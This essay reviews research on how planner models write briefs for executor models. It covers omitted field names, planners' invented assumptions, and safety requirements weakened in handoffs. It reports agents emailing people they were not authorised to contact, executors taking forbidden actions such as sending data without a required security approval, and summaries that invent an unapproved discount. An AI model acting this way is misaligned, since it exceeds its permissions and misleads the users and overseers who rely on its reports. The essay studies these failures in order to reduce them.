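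Even a true reason might lead an executor to override a firm instruction. Suppose the only single room left costs 2,150 euros, or has three steps at the door. An executor that gives most weight to getting the teams to talk might book it anyway. Voroshilov's experiment shows how this can happen. The manager's messages gave the agent a reason, which was that the firm's partners wanted to reach more people. When the agent's instructions contained no conditions, it usually acted on that reason by emailing people it had no right to contact, but it usually held back when they did contain conditions.

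Li and colleagues found that models misused rules less often when they had learned the reasons for them, but those reasons explained the limits themselves, so the finding does not resolve this worry. "Two guests cannot manage stairs" is a reason of this kind, and it should make an executor less likely to accept steps. "The teams should talk" is a reason for the whole task, and it can conflict with a limit. A planner that passes on the purpose of the dinner should therefore also pass on the reasons for any limits that the purpose might lead the executor to break.

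### Marking a reason as quoted or inferred

Lumbroso recommends that each important decision in a delegated job have a record with five parts: the options, the recommendation and who made it, the rationale, the level of confidence, and the evidence that would change the decision. This is too much for every line of a brief, but a planner can borrow the idea of showing where a reason came from and how far to rely on it. For the dinner, it might write:

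> The user said, "The two teams have just merged and I want them talking to each other." I infer that one shared room would be better than two, but she has not confirmed this. Use her reason and my inference to choose among venues that meet the firm requirements: space for 40 people on 12 March, a total price of no more than 2,000 euros, and step-free access, because two guests cannot manage stairs. You can set aside her preference for quiet, independent restaurants if necessary. If no venue meets the firm requirements and would also help the teams talk to each other, report the closest options and book nothing.

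If the planner quotes the user, a program can search the record for her exact words. This would catch an invented quotation, but not one taken out of context. The program couldn't check the planner's inferences about her reasons this way, so the executor should give them less weight. The executor could use an inference to choose between two good venues, but it shouldn't reject the only suitable restaurant on that basis without asking. If the user gave no reason, the planner should say so.

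Contract theory can help decide which instructions should be firm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report a standard result that when a contract doesn't cover a case, the authority to decide should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have the larger effect on the joint outcome. An executor that has spoken to the restaurants is well placed to choose between them and suggest a seating plan. The user should decide whether to spend more, move the date or accept a venue that some guests can't enter. Requirements that protect other people, such as consent to marketing or access for guests, should hold even when they conflict with the reason for a task.

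The planner shouldn't mark everything as firm, though. If it had marked the preference for independent restaurants as firm, the executor would have to reject a chain restaurant with one large room, even if that was the only place where the teams could sit together.

Software can enforce some limits whatever reason the executor was given. In another of Voroshilov's tests, the agent again had vague instructions, but a program checked each email before it went out. The agent tried to contact ineligible people between 2 and 12 times in every run. The program blocked every attempt, and in two runs the agent emailed nobody. A different test kept the check but also showed the agent the authorised task at every turn. The agent still searched too widely in 11 of 15 runs, but never tried to email anyone ineligible. A booking tool could also refuse to pay more than 2,000 euros, but that check would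 not catch a booking for two separate rooms.

Executors also have to keep the labels when they brief other models. The venue executor might write "the user wants one shared room" when it briefs another model to phone the restaurants. That model would then mistake the planner's guess for the user's instruction, and might turn down two rooms with open doors between them that she would gladly have accepted.

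## What goes wrong when a planner writes the brief

Few planners are likely to quote the user and label their own guesses unprompted. A more casual brief for the dinner might read:

> Find a restaurant in the city centre for a dinner for 40 people on 12 March, with a budget of around 2,000 euros. Step-free access would be helpful.

This brief has three faults. It omits the merger of the two teams and the user's taste for quiet, independent restaurants. An omission is something in the record that matters to the executor's choices but is missing from the brief. The brief also adds an assumption, because the user never mentioned the city centre. Finally, it weakens her requirements on cost and access. It still mentions both, but the executor could now book a cellar at 2,100 euros without violating either.

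If the brief omits something, the executor lacks information, though it may still find the right answer by luck or general knowledge. An added assumption sends it to look in the wrong place. If the brief weakens a requirement, the executor has the information but treats it as optional. All three faults can happen by accident. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates such accidental losses from tampering, in which somebody changes a requirement on purpose, because the two need different remedies.

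### Omission: the missing field name

Omissions are usually hard to count because someone must first decide what the brief should have contained. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) found one kind of omission that a program can count. The benchmark tests whether a model can build an AI agent for a business. The model interviews a simulated business user, who describes the job in broad terms and gives specifics only when asked. The model then builds the agent, and the benchmark scores that agent on data the model has never seen.

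In the software that Srivastava and colleagues wrote for the benchmark, a planner conducts the interview and delegates the programming to an executor. The planner sends the executor two pieces of free text, one for the task and one for the context. Each call starts a new conversation, although files in the shared workspace persist. The planner gets sensible but general guidance on delegating. It is told to provide clear task descriptions and relevant context, and told that the executor "handles implementation details".

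One such detail is the field name "file_data". Three of the benchmark's seven tasks involve attached documents, and each document's contents arrive in that field. The planner's standing instructions include this name, and the executor needs it too, because a program that looks for the document under any other name will find nothing.

In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 was making an agent to check documents for breaches of company policy. The planner mentioned that there might be files, then wrote, "The document text is whatever is in the input". The executor had to guess the field names, so its code looked for "content", "data" and "b64", and the finished agent never saw the contracts it was supposed to review. It still scored 0.37 out of 1, presumably because some of its verdicts happened to be right, so nobody could have told from the score alone that the agent hadn't seen the contracts. In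 a sibling build, the planner told the executor to decode the "file data", and that agent scored 0.50.

Srivastava and colleagues then audited 292 builds by seven models. They searched each agent's code for the field name and checked whether its answers had the required fields. For each failure, they worked out whether the planner never had the name, had it but didn't pass it on, or passed it on to an executor that got it wrong.

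The planner knew the name but left it out in 29 of the 292 builds, or about 10%. All 29 cases involved attachments, so a fairer rate is 29 of the 126 builds that had to read any, or 23%. The compliance task from the example accounted for 24 of these cases, out of only 42 builds. The audit also found 25 builds whose answers lacked required fields, but the briefs did not cause those omissions. In 19 of them the planner had never obtained the requirement from the user, and in the other six the executor had the information and made a mistake.

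Each model made 18 builds that had to read attachments:

| Model | Builds in which the planner left out the field name |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 |

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that strong models are largely immune to this loss. The table mostly supports them, but Opus 4.8 lost the name four times and Kimi K3 never did, even though Opus 4.8 scored higher on the benchmark overall. Nearly all the losses happened on the compliance task, which made up only six of each model's 18 builds, so a count of zero doesn't show that a model never makes this mistake.

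On the compliance task, the builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, against 0.44 for the others. Part of that gap is probably due to the weaker models, which lost the name more often and would have built worse agents even with a perfect brief. The audit doesn't separate the effect of losing the name from the effect of using a weaker model.

Runs of the same models without a handoff are better evidence that the handoff matters. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 in Codex, with a single agent that read the file describing the interface and wrote the code itself. All 54 builds with attachments read them. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their own executor the same file, which would prevent this loss but wouldn't make the planner better at writing briefs.

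The 10% figure is a minimum, even for field names, because the audit counted a failure as the executor's mistake if the planner passed the name on only after the executor had written the code. More importantly, a simple search can detect a missing field name, but it can't detect other missing context when nobody knows how the planner would have worded it. Such context includes business rules, answers the user gave in the interview, and the conditions under which someone will test the agent, all of which Srivastava and colleagues list as things planners fail to pass on.

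They suspect that such losses help explain why Opus 5 did worse in their software than in Claude Code, even though it never lost the field name. The evidence is mixed. When the builder wrote its own tests and used them to try to improve the agent, Opus 5 scored 44.7% in their software and 59.1% in Claude Code. Without that stage, it scored 55.7% in their software and 51.7% in Claude Code.

### Added assumptions: the novel that became a song

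A planner can also put too much in the brief. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked models for simple facts that they could look up on the web: the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates when they won, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. Each request covered several items whose answers did not depend on each other. Such requests should suit delegation well, since each executor can take one item without needing to know about the rest.

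The study compared four set-ups. In the first, a model answered from memory. In the second, a single agent had the whole request and could search the web. In the third, forced delegation, a planner without web access had to split the request and send each part to an executor that could search. In the fourth, optional delegation, the planner could also answer a part from memory if it judged that it had the answer. The planner and executors were copies of the same model, and each executor saw only the text the planner wrote for it.

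Stojanovska and colleagues ran every setup twice, once on older facts and once on facts too recent to have been in the models' training data. The averages below cover four 2025 models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on recent facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No web access | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
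| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Forced delegation did as well as a single agent on older facts but scored nine points lower on recent ones, although the executors had the same search tools. One reason is that planners often rewrote the question using information from their training, which didn't cover recent facts.

GPT-5 had to find the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez that shares its title with an older song. It briefed its executor to find the year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron". The executor followed the brief and correctly replied that the song came out in 2015, so the user got a wrong answer.

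The wording of the requests partly explains GPT-5's error. A typical request in this part of the study was for the release year of each title on a list, and it did not state that the titles were books. The planner therefore had to infer what kind of work to look for or leave that unspecified. However, the planner had the full list of five books as context. The executor received only one title, so it had no other titles to suggest that the song was the wrong match.

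Another of GPT-5's briefs was worse, because the executor followed it despite finding evidence against it. The planner asked for the year of "the most notable film or short film" called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel appeared in the executor's search results three times, but the executor guessed 1913, and the planner passed that on as the answer. If the brief had given only the title, the executor would probably have chosen the novel. An added detail can therefore do more harm than a missing one, because it can lead the executor to reject the right answer even after finding it.

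To measure how often this happened, Stojanovska and colleagues had a language model compare each brief with the original request and list what the planner had added. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 added details about older books, it was right 93% of the time about the medium, such as a novel or a film, and 95% of the time about the author. For recent books, it was right about the medium 6% of the time and never about the author. With optional delegation, the figures for recent books were 4% and zero. GPT-5 named an author much less often for recent books, so the zeros may rest on few cases. It seems to have detected that it lacked the authors' names, but it went on naming the medium.

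Forbidding planners to add anything would prevent these errors but also remove some useful help. In one of the study's examples, a planner added the author's name, Kristen Ashley, to a search for her novel *Sebring*, which helped the executor find the right book. Such additions help when the planner is familiar with the subject but can mislead the executor when it isn't, and the wording of the brief doesn't show which is the case.

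Single agents made wrong assumptions too. When GPT-5 worked alone on recent books, the medium it added to its search queries was right 63% of the time, and the author it added was again never right. It still got 91% of the answers right, compared with 60% under forced delegation. Stojanovska and colleagues explain that a single agent can see its guess and the results that contradict it, so it can drop the guess. An executor can't tell that "song" came from the planner, not the user.

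Added assumptions explain only part of the nine-point gap between forced delegation and the single agent. Executors also failed to tell the planner about web pages they could not open, so it sometimes sent another executor to the same page. GPT-5's score fell most on recent growth rates, from 0.89 to 0.35, where the planner could not have mistaken a novel for a song. The effect also varied by model. Qwen did better with forced delegation than alone in six of eight comparisons. The books give the clearest evidence of what planners add, but the study covers only 100 recent titles.

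For the dinner, the planner might add "in the city centre" because most company dinners are held there. This would have much the same effect as "song". The executor would pass over a suitable independent restaurant near the office, and its report wouldn't show why.

### Weakening: the requirement that no longer binds

In the third fault, the brief mentions a requirement but no longer presents it as binding, so a check for missing information would not catch the problem. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between information that remains available and a requirement that still restricts what the next agent may do. In the paper's main example, one model reviews a request to send a summary to an outside vendor before a deadline. It correctly finds that the company's rules require a security review and that nobody has given the approval. The handoff then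 describes the approval as "a formality" that can be completed later and shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing but still asks to send the summary.

A check for omissions would pass this handoff because it mentions the approval, which the executor also understood. But the approval's role in the decision changed from a condition for sending to a remark about sending. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) had earlier introduced the term "constraint drift" for cases in which a safety rule remains in the text but no longer governs the action that matters.

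Sun and colleagues tested this in 1,296 runs on invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log. In each run, a model that could see everything first had to identify the unmet requirement. A second call wrote a handoff, and a third, which could see the handoff but not the full policy, chose an action from a list. They kept only runs in which the first call identified the requirement correctly, so later failures could not be due to the planner missing it.

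In 336 of the runs, the handoff carried the requirement forward in full, and no executor took a forbidden action. In the other 960, Sun and colleagues had the handoff written under conditions likely to weaken the requirement. Some handoffs had to be shorter, some had to fit the requirement into a plan already under way, and others left the missing approval for someone later in the process to settle. The facts and permissions stayed the same throughout.

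The requirement lost its force in about half of the altered handoffs, and about 28% led the executor to choose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the approval to someone later in the process, the requirement lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and 60.8% led to a forbidden action. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement in 97.2% of handoffs, but only 31.9% led to a forbidden action. Perhaps an executor is more cautious when a handoff is vague than when it implies that somebody else will deal with the problem, though the conditions differed in other ways too.

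The share of handoffs that lost the requirement's force also varied by model. Counting altered and unaltered handoffs together, it ranged from 16.2% for the largest Qwen model in the main test to 70.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning switched off. GPT-5.4-mini weakened the requirement in 22.7% of its runs but never took the forbidden action, because it was careful enough as an executor to make up for its faulty handoffs.

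The altered conditions were designed to encourage weakening, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary planner weakens a requirement. Sun and colleagues also told the executors to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop them, which makes a forbidden action more likely once a "must" has become a caveat. Their count of weakened handoffs includes some that left out part of the requirement altogether. The milder conditions are better evidence about normal use. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened 12 of 48 requirements, and no forbidden action followed.

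Chen and colleagues mention other 2026 research with a similar result in a different setting, where handoff summaries kept the facts but lost the limits on using them.

### Repairing a weakened requirement

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a better handoff would restore the requirement's effect. They gave each of 64 damaged handoffs to two executors, which recognised the requirement in only 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. They then added four statements to every handoff: that the action must stop, which condition was unmet, who could resolve it, and what the executor could safely do meanwhile. With these additions, the executors recognised the requirement in 99.2% of runs and never chose a forbidden action.

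The instruction to stop mattered most. When Sun and colleagues left it out and added the other three, recognition reached only 40.6%, and 7.0% of runs still ended in a forbidden action. When they left out any one of the others instead, recognition stayed above 90% and no runs ended in a forbidden action. In a related test with newly written handoffs, executors that received no repair took the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding only the unmet condition lowered that rate to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop lowered it to zero.

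A planner could easily overlook the difference between stating a condition ("Two guests cannot manage stairs") and stating what follows from it ("Do not book a venue with steps at the entrance"). A sensible executor should be able to infer the second from the first, but the experiment suggests that a planner shouldn't rely on that, especially if the rest of the brief sounds relaxed about access.

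Sun and colleagues wrote the repair's four statements from the original facts and corrected the handoff's recommended action where needed. Their test therefore shows that executors follow a well-stated requirement, but not that a planner would write one. A planner that treats the approval as a formality would have no reason to write "stop".

In the same study, prompting the executor to check for authorisation before acting cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, although the handoffs were as faulty as before. This safeguard is useful, but it can hide the faults from anyone who looks only at the final actions. The next model to read the handoffs might not have the same safeguard.

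### Losing the "probably"

A planner can also turn a tentative statement into a firm one, which may be just as harmful as weakening a firm one. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company in which models played several roles and passed information along through summaries and records. In one scenario, a finance manager says in a meeting that he is personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer, but the pricing committee, which has to approve it, has not done so.

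In 137 of 146 cases, the first summary of the meeting misrepresented how tentative the manager had been, but only three summaries misstated whether the company had made a decision. The next document, the customer's entry in the sales database, had a field for the status of the deal and misstated the decision in 43 of 150 cases. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email to the customer misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

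The summary was still nearly true without the words "personally inclined", but the omission led to another error. The model that filled in the database had only the summary, and it sometimes resolved the uncertainty by adding an approval that nobody had given. These were summaries between colleagues rather than briefs from a planner, and they concerned a single invented meeting, but the same thing could plausibly happen to a brief. If the user says her budget is "2,000, though I could ask for a bit more for the right place", a planner might write "budget: 2,000 euros", and an executor would then reject the one restaurant for which she would have asked for more.

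Later steps can catch errors like these. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, the error arose in 96 cases, and the workflow stopped 60 of them before they reached the customer. But 35 of those 60 were caught at a single step, when the model playing the sales representative decided whether to send the email. When an executor books a restaurant directly, no other model checks the booking first.

### Shown causes and suspected ones

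The experiments establish some causes fairly well. Sun and colleagues kept the facts fixed and varied the handoff, so the wording must have changed how the executors behaved. *Lost in Delegation* gives good evidence that a planner's additions become unreliable when the material is unfamiliar, because GPT-5 fell from 93% right to 6% right on the same kind of question when it didn't know the books. AppSci-Bench gives somewhat weaker evidence that splitting the work between planner and executor causes omissions. The models never failed to read an attachment when one agent did all the work, but those runs used Claude Code and Codex, which also differ from the benchmark's own software in other ways.

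It is much less clear why a planner fails to write down a fact that is in its context. Pressure to be brief may be one cause. Summaries do lose information, but Sun and colleagues also changed the handoff's format and framing when they shortened it, so they can't attribute the damage to length. Repeated summaries that kept the handoff's original structure weakened the requirement in 27.8% of cases, compared with 97.2% for the other kind. In AppSci-Bench, the planner never reached its token limit, so the limit can't have forced it to drop a field name, though a habit of writing briefly could still have led it to do so.

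Planners might also judge relevance by what usually matters in similar tasks. A typical programming brief describes what the program should do, and a field name looks like the sort of implementation detail that the guidance told the planner to leave to the executor. The customer-calls task in AppSci-Bench offers some support for this idea. Its specification explicitly stated that the agent should decode "file_data" to read the transcript, and planners lost the name in only one of 42 builds. The compliance specification had no such instruction, and planners lost the name in 24. Perhaps planners copy what the task description presents as part of the job and drop what they know only from elsewhere. But the two tasks differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the effect of this difference alone.

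Planners may also write for a reader who already knows what they know. "The document text is whatever is in the input" makes sense to anyone who has seen the input. Junior doctors make a similar mistake when they overestimate how much their replacements have understood. In *SearchSwarm*, a paper on a system for long research tasks, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) noticed that executors given a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or reinvestigate what the planner had already confirmed. They therefore require the planner to write as if to "a new collaborator joining the investigation", and to explain why the subtask matters, what is settled or still uncertain, and what the planner has already ruled out.

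After training on examples of this behaviour, their model scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, up from 43.4. The training also taught it when to delegate and how to use the results, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the fuller briefs. The rule seemed necessary, which hints that planners don't treat the executor as a newcomer unless reminded, but a planner might also write a bare instruction because it is quicker.

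Srivastava and colleagues also hypothesize that weaker models lose track of details over a long task. That would fit their table, and it would mean that the planner had forgotten the field name by the time it wrote the brief. A planner that has forgotten a fact needs to reread the record, whereas one that overestimates its reader needs information about what the executor can see. Asking the planner for the field name immediately after it sends the brief could distinguish the two explanations, because a correct answer would rule out forgetting.

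Some failures that seem to come from the brief have another cause. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes handoff messages that correctly recorded an operation as complete, after which the receiving model performed it again. A fuller brief would not have helped there. To judge fairly whether the planner is at fault, one has to check what the executor received before looking at what it did.

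### Facts and requirements, but few preferences

The central examples in the three main studies are a field name, a publication year and a missing approval. Each has a right answer that a program or a judge can look up. That is a good reason to study them first, but much of what a user tells a planner has no such answer. None of the three studies measured how often a brief loses a personal preference, and their rates can't be assumed to apply to preferences.

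A lost preference would be harder to notice. The agent that looked for the wrong field never saw its documents, and the user who asked about a novel could check the year on its cover. But if the planner leaves a user's taste in restaurants out of the brief, she may never learn that the executor passed over a restaurant she would have preferred.

Planners may also be bad at filling in preferences. GPT-5's additions were right for books it had learned about in training and nearly always wrong for unfamiliar ones. A private person's taste is more like an unfamiliar book, because the training data almost certainly contain nothing about her.

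A brief can weaken a requirement by turning it into a suggestion, but a preference is already meant as a suggestion. The greater danger may be that the planner makes the preference firmer than the user meant, for example by writing "independent restaurants only". If the executing model then turned down a suitable chain restaurant, only the user could tell that this was the wrong choice, and only if she knew the restaurant had been an option.

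## Briefs with fixed fields

One way to keep a planner from turning a taste into a rule is to give tastes and rules separate places in the brief. In a fixed-field brief, the planner writes under a set of named headings, such as goal, constraints and reason, though what it writes there may still be ordinary prose. A fairly full brief for the dinner, without headings, might read:

> Find a venue for a dinner for 40 people on 12 March. The total must not exceed 2,000 euros. Two guests cannot manage stairs, so rule out any venue with steps on the way to the table. The user likes quiet, independent restaurants. Two teams have just merged, and she wants them talking to each other. She has not said whether the 2,000 euros must cover wine.

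With fixed fields, the same brief would look like this:

| Field | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Find a venue for a dinner for 40 people on 12 March |
| Constraints | Total of no more than 2,000 euros; no steps on the way to the table |
| Preferences | Quiet, independent restaurants |
| Background | Two guests cannot manage stairs |
| Reason | Two teams have just merged, and the user wants them talking to each other |
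| Open questions | Must the 2,000 euros cover wine? |

The two versions contain the same information, and a capable executor should do about equally well with either. If planners reliably wrote the first, there would be little reason to ask for the second.

### What a field can do

An empty field reminds the planner to include something it might otherwise leave out. The first brief for this dinner gave only the headcount, the date and the budget. A planner using the form above would have had to look through the conversation for something to put under "Reason". But a form covers only what its designer thought of. Anthropic's four items for a brief would make a good form, yet a planner could complete it without mentioning the merger.

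Fields also give each fact a place, so a person checking the brief knows where to find the budget. The executor can tell from a field's heading how firmly to treat what is under it. For example, it can set aside "quiet, independent restaurants" under "Preferences" but not under "Constraints".

With fixed fields, a planner can put a fact in the wrong one. If it writes "two guests cannot manage stairs" under "Background" and nothing about steps under "Constraints", the executor has the fact but may not treat it as a limit. This is why the instruction to stop mattered so much when Sun and colleagues repaired weakened requirements.

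Fixed fields also let a program refuse to start the executor while "Reason" is blank. With a prose brief, the program would have to interpret the text to detect that the reason was missing. It still can't determine whether the user gave the reason or the planner guessed it. It also can't test a restaurant against the constraints unless they are written in a formal language with exact rules of meaning.

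The word "none" is particularly ambiguous. Under "Preferences", it could mean that the user has no preferences, that the planner never asked, or that the planner has lost what she said. A stricter form could allow only a quotation from the user, "asked, none given" or "not asked". The entry "not asked" would at least make clear to the executor that the user may have a view.

MetaGPT, a framework that Hong, Zhuge and colleagues presented in 2024, divides software development among models with specialised roles. Each role produces a prescribed document that the next role works from. Other systems of the time, such as AutoGen, had their models coordinate through conversation.

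*MarkovSim* (2026) describes a current system of this kind, which runs computer simulations for engineers. One agent writes a problem specification, a second turns it into a simulation plan, and a third carries out the plan. The specification is a folder with a text description of the task and any figures or data files the text refers to. The plan has a folder for each stage and each step. Each agent starts from the previous agent's document and never sees the messages in which that agent reasoned.

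The layout is fixed, but the contents are mostly prose. The engineer also approves both documents before the next agent starts. Few planners offer their users this check. It probably catches more than searching for blank fields would, because the engineer knows what the simulation is for.

### Facts without a field, and fields with the wrong contents

Suppose the merger is still confidential. The executor needs to know about it to choose the room, but must not mention it to any restaurant. None of the six fields is an obvious place for this restriction. The planner could add it to "Constraints", but could also leave it out because the form looks complete without it.

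Facts without a field probably tend to get lost in this way, though no published experiment appears to have measured it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it, whether a field for restrictions on using information helps those restrictions survive. They wrote 36 short office scenarios that mixed the facts the next agent needed with private information and phrases restricting its use, such as "do not mention the appointment". Models wrote handoffs in five ways, and a judge model scored how well each restricting phrase survived, from 1 for preserved to 0 for absent.

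| Form of the handoff | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free prose | 0.976 | 0.781 |
| Prose with a length limit | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Prose with an instruction to keep the restrictions | 0.959 | 0.949 |
| Template with separate sections | 0.984 | 0.949 |
| Typed fields, including one for restrictions | 0.938 | 0.834 |

With both models, the typed fields did worse than both the simple template and prose with one added instruction. Each score comes from only 36 handoffs, so the small differences for GPT-5-mini may be chance. The scenarios were also short, averaging 29 words, so the models had little to sort through. Still, the results give no reason to think that a restriction will reach the executor just because the form has a field for it.

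How well a field works depends heavily on what the planner writes in it. In another test, Wang and colleagues gave executors handoffs in which every fact came with a list of the people allowed to learn it. The researchers filled in the lists themselves, correctly at first, and the executors then had to write something for a particular audience. None of the 48 outputs from GPT-5-mini or the 48 from DeepSeek leaked private information. When the researchers reversed the lists, 44 of GPT-5-mini's outputs and 38 of DeepSeek's did, about as many as with no restriction at all. With 30% of the labels wrong, the figures were 11 and 15.

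Every field in these handoffs was filled in, so a program that checked for blank fields would have passed them all. It would also have passed a field that contained only "use discretion". In a related test, two models leaked confidential information 35 and 24 times in 48 outputs when given that phrase, and twice each when told plainly that the information was confidential.

### One brief copied through six handoffs

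A fact in the brief can still be lost if executors brief other executors. Zeng tested whether the brief's format affects this. A program generated briefs about software migrations, incidents and logistics, each with twelve invented facts, such as who owned a task, how many days remained, or which step was forbidden. A model rewrote each brief in a set format. In five more calls, the model rewrote the previous message, each time with the instruction to pass on the complete handoff.

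Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose
- prose with a precision instruction, to include every fact and copy names, numbers and codes exactly
- JSON, a standard way of storing data under named fields, with six fixed fields (title, people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions)
- triples, in which each line has a subject, a relation and an object
- key-value lines, which pair each fact with a name but have no fixed set of names

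To score a message, a strong model read it and answered twelve questions, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

The strong model in the relay, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts through all six handoffs in every format. Prose with the precision instruction kept 100% and JSON 99.8%, but the prose messages averaged 143 tokens and the JSON messages 194. The model also did about four times as much hidden reasoning to produce the JSON, which widened the difference in price. For a model this strong, then, a single sentence of instruction preserved facts as well as a form did. When Zeng had the model work out at each handoff which item was most urgent, its messages grew by 24 to 53%, but it kept almost exactly as many facts. Zeng also began repeating the test with a second strong model, mimo-v2.5-pro, and the completed part showed much the same pattern.

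The weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and it had trouble filling in the form. After its first rewriting, JSON kept 80.0% of the facts, compared with 96.2% for prose with the precision instruction. Over the next five handoffs, JSON lost only 4.7 percentage points, while the precise prose lost 14.5 and free prose lost 21.8. The precise prose was still ahead at the end, by about 82% to 75%, although with 50 briefs this gap could be due to chance. If both kept losing facts at these rates, JSON would overtake the precise prose at about the ninth or tenth handoff, but most chains of executors are far shorter than that.

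Zeng suggests that a fixed set of fields helps by giving each fact a fixed place. The results for key-value lines support this. They started with 76.5% of the facts, about as few as JSON, and then lost three times as much. This is fairly good evidence that fixed places protect facts, at least when a weak model does the copying. However, JSON was the only format with fixed fields, and models have seen a lot of JSON in training, so familiarity might explain some of the result.

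Zeng also planted errors in the weak model's messages by having a program replace the name of a task's owner with another plausible name after the third handoff. The wrong name was still there after the sixth handoff in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the format (97% with JSON). Correct names survived about equally often. Nothing else in a brief contradicted the wrong name, so the model had no way to correct it. The error didn't noticeably damage the other eleven facts in any format.

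A date field for the dinner would therefore pass on "12 May" as faithfully as "12 March", and would do the same with a guess the planner had entered as a fact.

Zeng's briefs suited the form unusually well because their facts were about people, quantities, constraints, dependencies and prohibitions, and the form had a field for each. The briefs contained no preferences or reasons. The models were also told to copy everything, so they never had to choose what to pass on.

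### Taking over unfinished work

HSC-Bench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (October 2026), does involve selection. In its 739 invented tasks, GPT-5 does the first part of a job and another model takes over. In one kind of task, the user has settled on a plan and later changes the target region, and the new model has to keep the plan and update the region. In another, GPT-5 has already changed the address on an order, and the new model should report the change without repeating it. The scoring checks 8 to 17 requirements per task.

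GPT-4.1 condensed the history for the new model in two ways. One was a summary in prose. The other was a structured state, which organised the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The benchmark's designers held the length of the two constant and compared them with the last part of the transcript, the full history, and a "target state" that gave the new model the correct answers directly. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in the following share of tasks:

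| What GPT-5.4 received | Tasks with every requirement met |
| --- | --- |
| Prose summary | 42.8% |
| Last part of the transcript | 44.7% |
| Structured state | 52.1% |
| Full history | 57.9% |
| Target state | 85.3% |

The structured state beat the prose summary by 9.3 percentage points, but the comparison was not quite fair. The length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries. For tasks about files, GPT-4.1 also had the names of the fields in the final report when it prepared the structured state, but not when it wrote the summary. In the 429 tasks with neither problem, the structured state still raised the average score by 3.0 points out of 100, compared with 5.4 points over all the tasks. This advantage may not come from the layout, since GPT-4.1 could have selected different facts for the two versions. The new model also had to write its report in named fields, which may have favoured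 notes already organised that way.

Even with the full history, GPT-5.4 missed at least one requirement in 42% of tasks, so having the history does not ensure that a model works out what follows from it. A planner could help by working that out and telling the executor, but it might make mistakes, whereas the target state was correct by design.

The designers also compared the structured state with the last part of the transcript for six models. All six did better with the structured state under the benchmark's normal scoring. The designers then added a requirement that the report's tool-observations field match the order's status. The table shows how many percentage points the structured state added to the share of tasks in which a model met every requirement.

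| Model taking over | Normal scoring | With the added requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.4 | +6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +9.1 | −9.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +12.2 | −7.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | +10.6 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | +12.2 | −3.9 |
| Kimi K2 | +9.1 | −5.3 |

Under the stricter scoring, five of the six advantages became disadvantages. Only Qwen's disadvantage has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, so these results don't establish that the structured state is worse. But the original advantages are a weak basis for recommending fixed fields in general, because one extra requirement can reverse them.

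The averages also don't show which facts the models reported less accurately. Across the six models, the structured state raised correct reporting of completed actions from 77.3% to 87.3%, but lowered it for a running total from 75.0% to 68.4% and for the language to use from 62.2% to 51.5%. The published results don't explain these declines. GPT-4.1 may have left the facts out, or the new models may have misread them. Although 536 of the 739 tasks improved for at least one model, only 48 improved for all six.

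Taking over a job also differs from starting one on a planner's instructions. In HSC-Bench, the new model inherits choices already on record, and most of the requirements are about reporting them correctly. An executor looking for a restaurant has to make new choices for the user, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the user would like them.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that take over interrupted tasks and found free-form notes competitive with structured ones under several conditions. Its structured notes always covered the same points, including what had changed, what evidence the first agent had seen, what remained uncertain and what might need undoing. The paper recommends structured notes partly because they are easier to inspect, filter and reuse. A company that wants to review thousands of briefs would benefit from this, even if each executor would have done just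 as well with a free-form paragraph.

### The dispute over format rules and reasoning

A form might also harm the planner's thinking. To write a good brief for the dinner, the planner has to realise that merged teams would be better off in one room. If it has to produce valid fields at the same time, it might do less of this reasoning. Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether format rules have this effect. Most of their evidence comes from models answering maths problems and puzzles, so it applies to briefs only by analogy.

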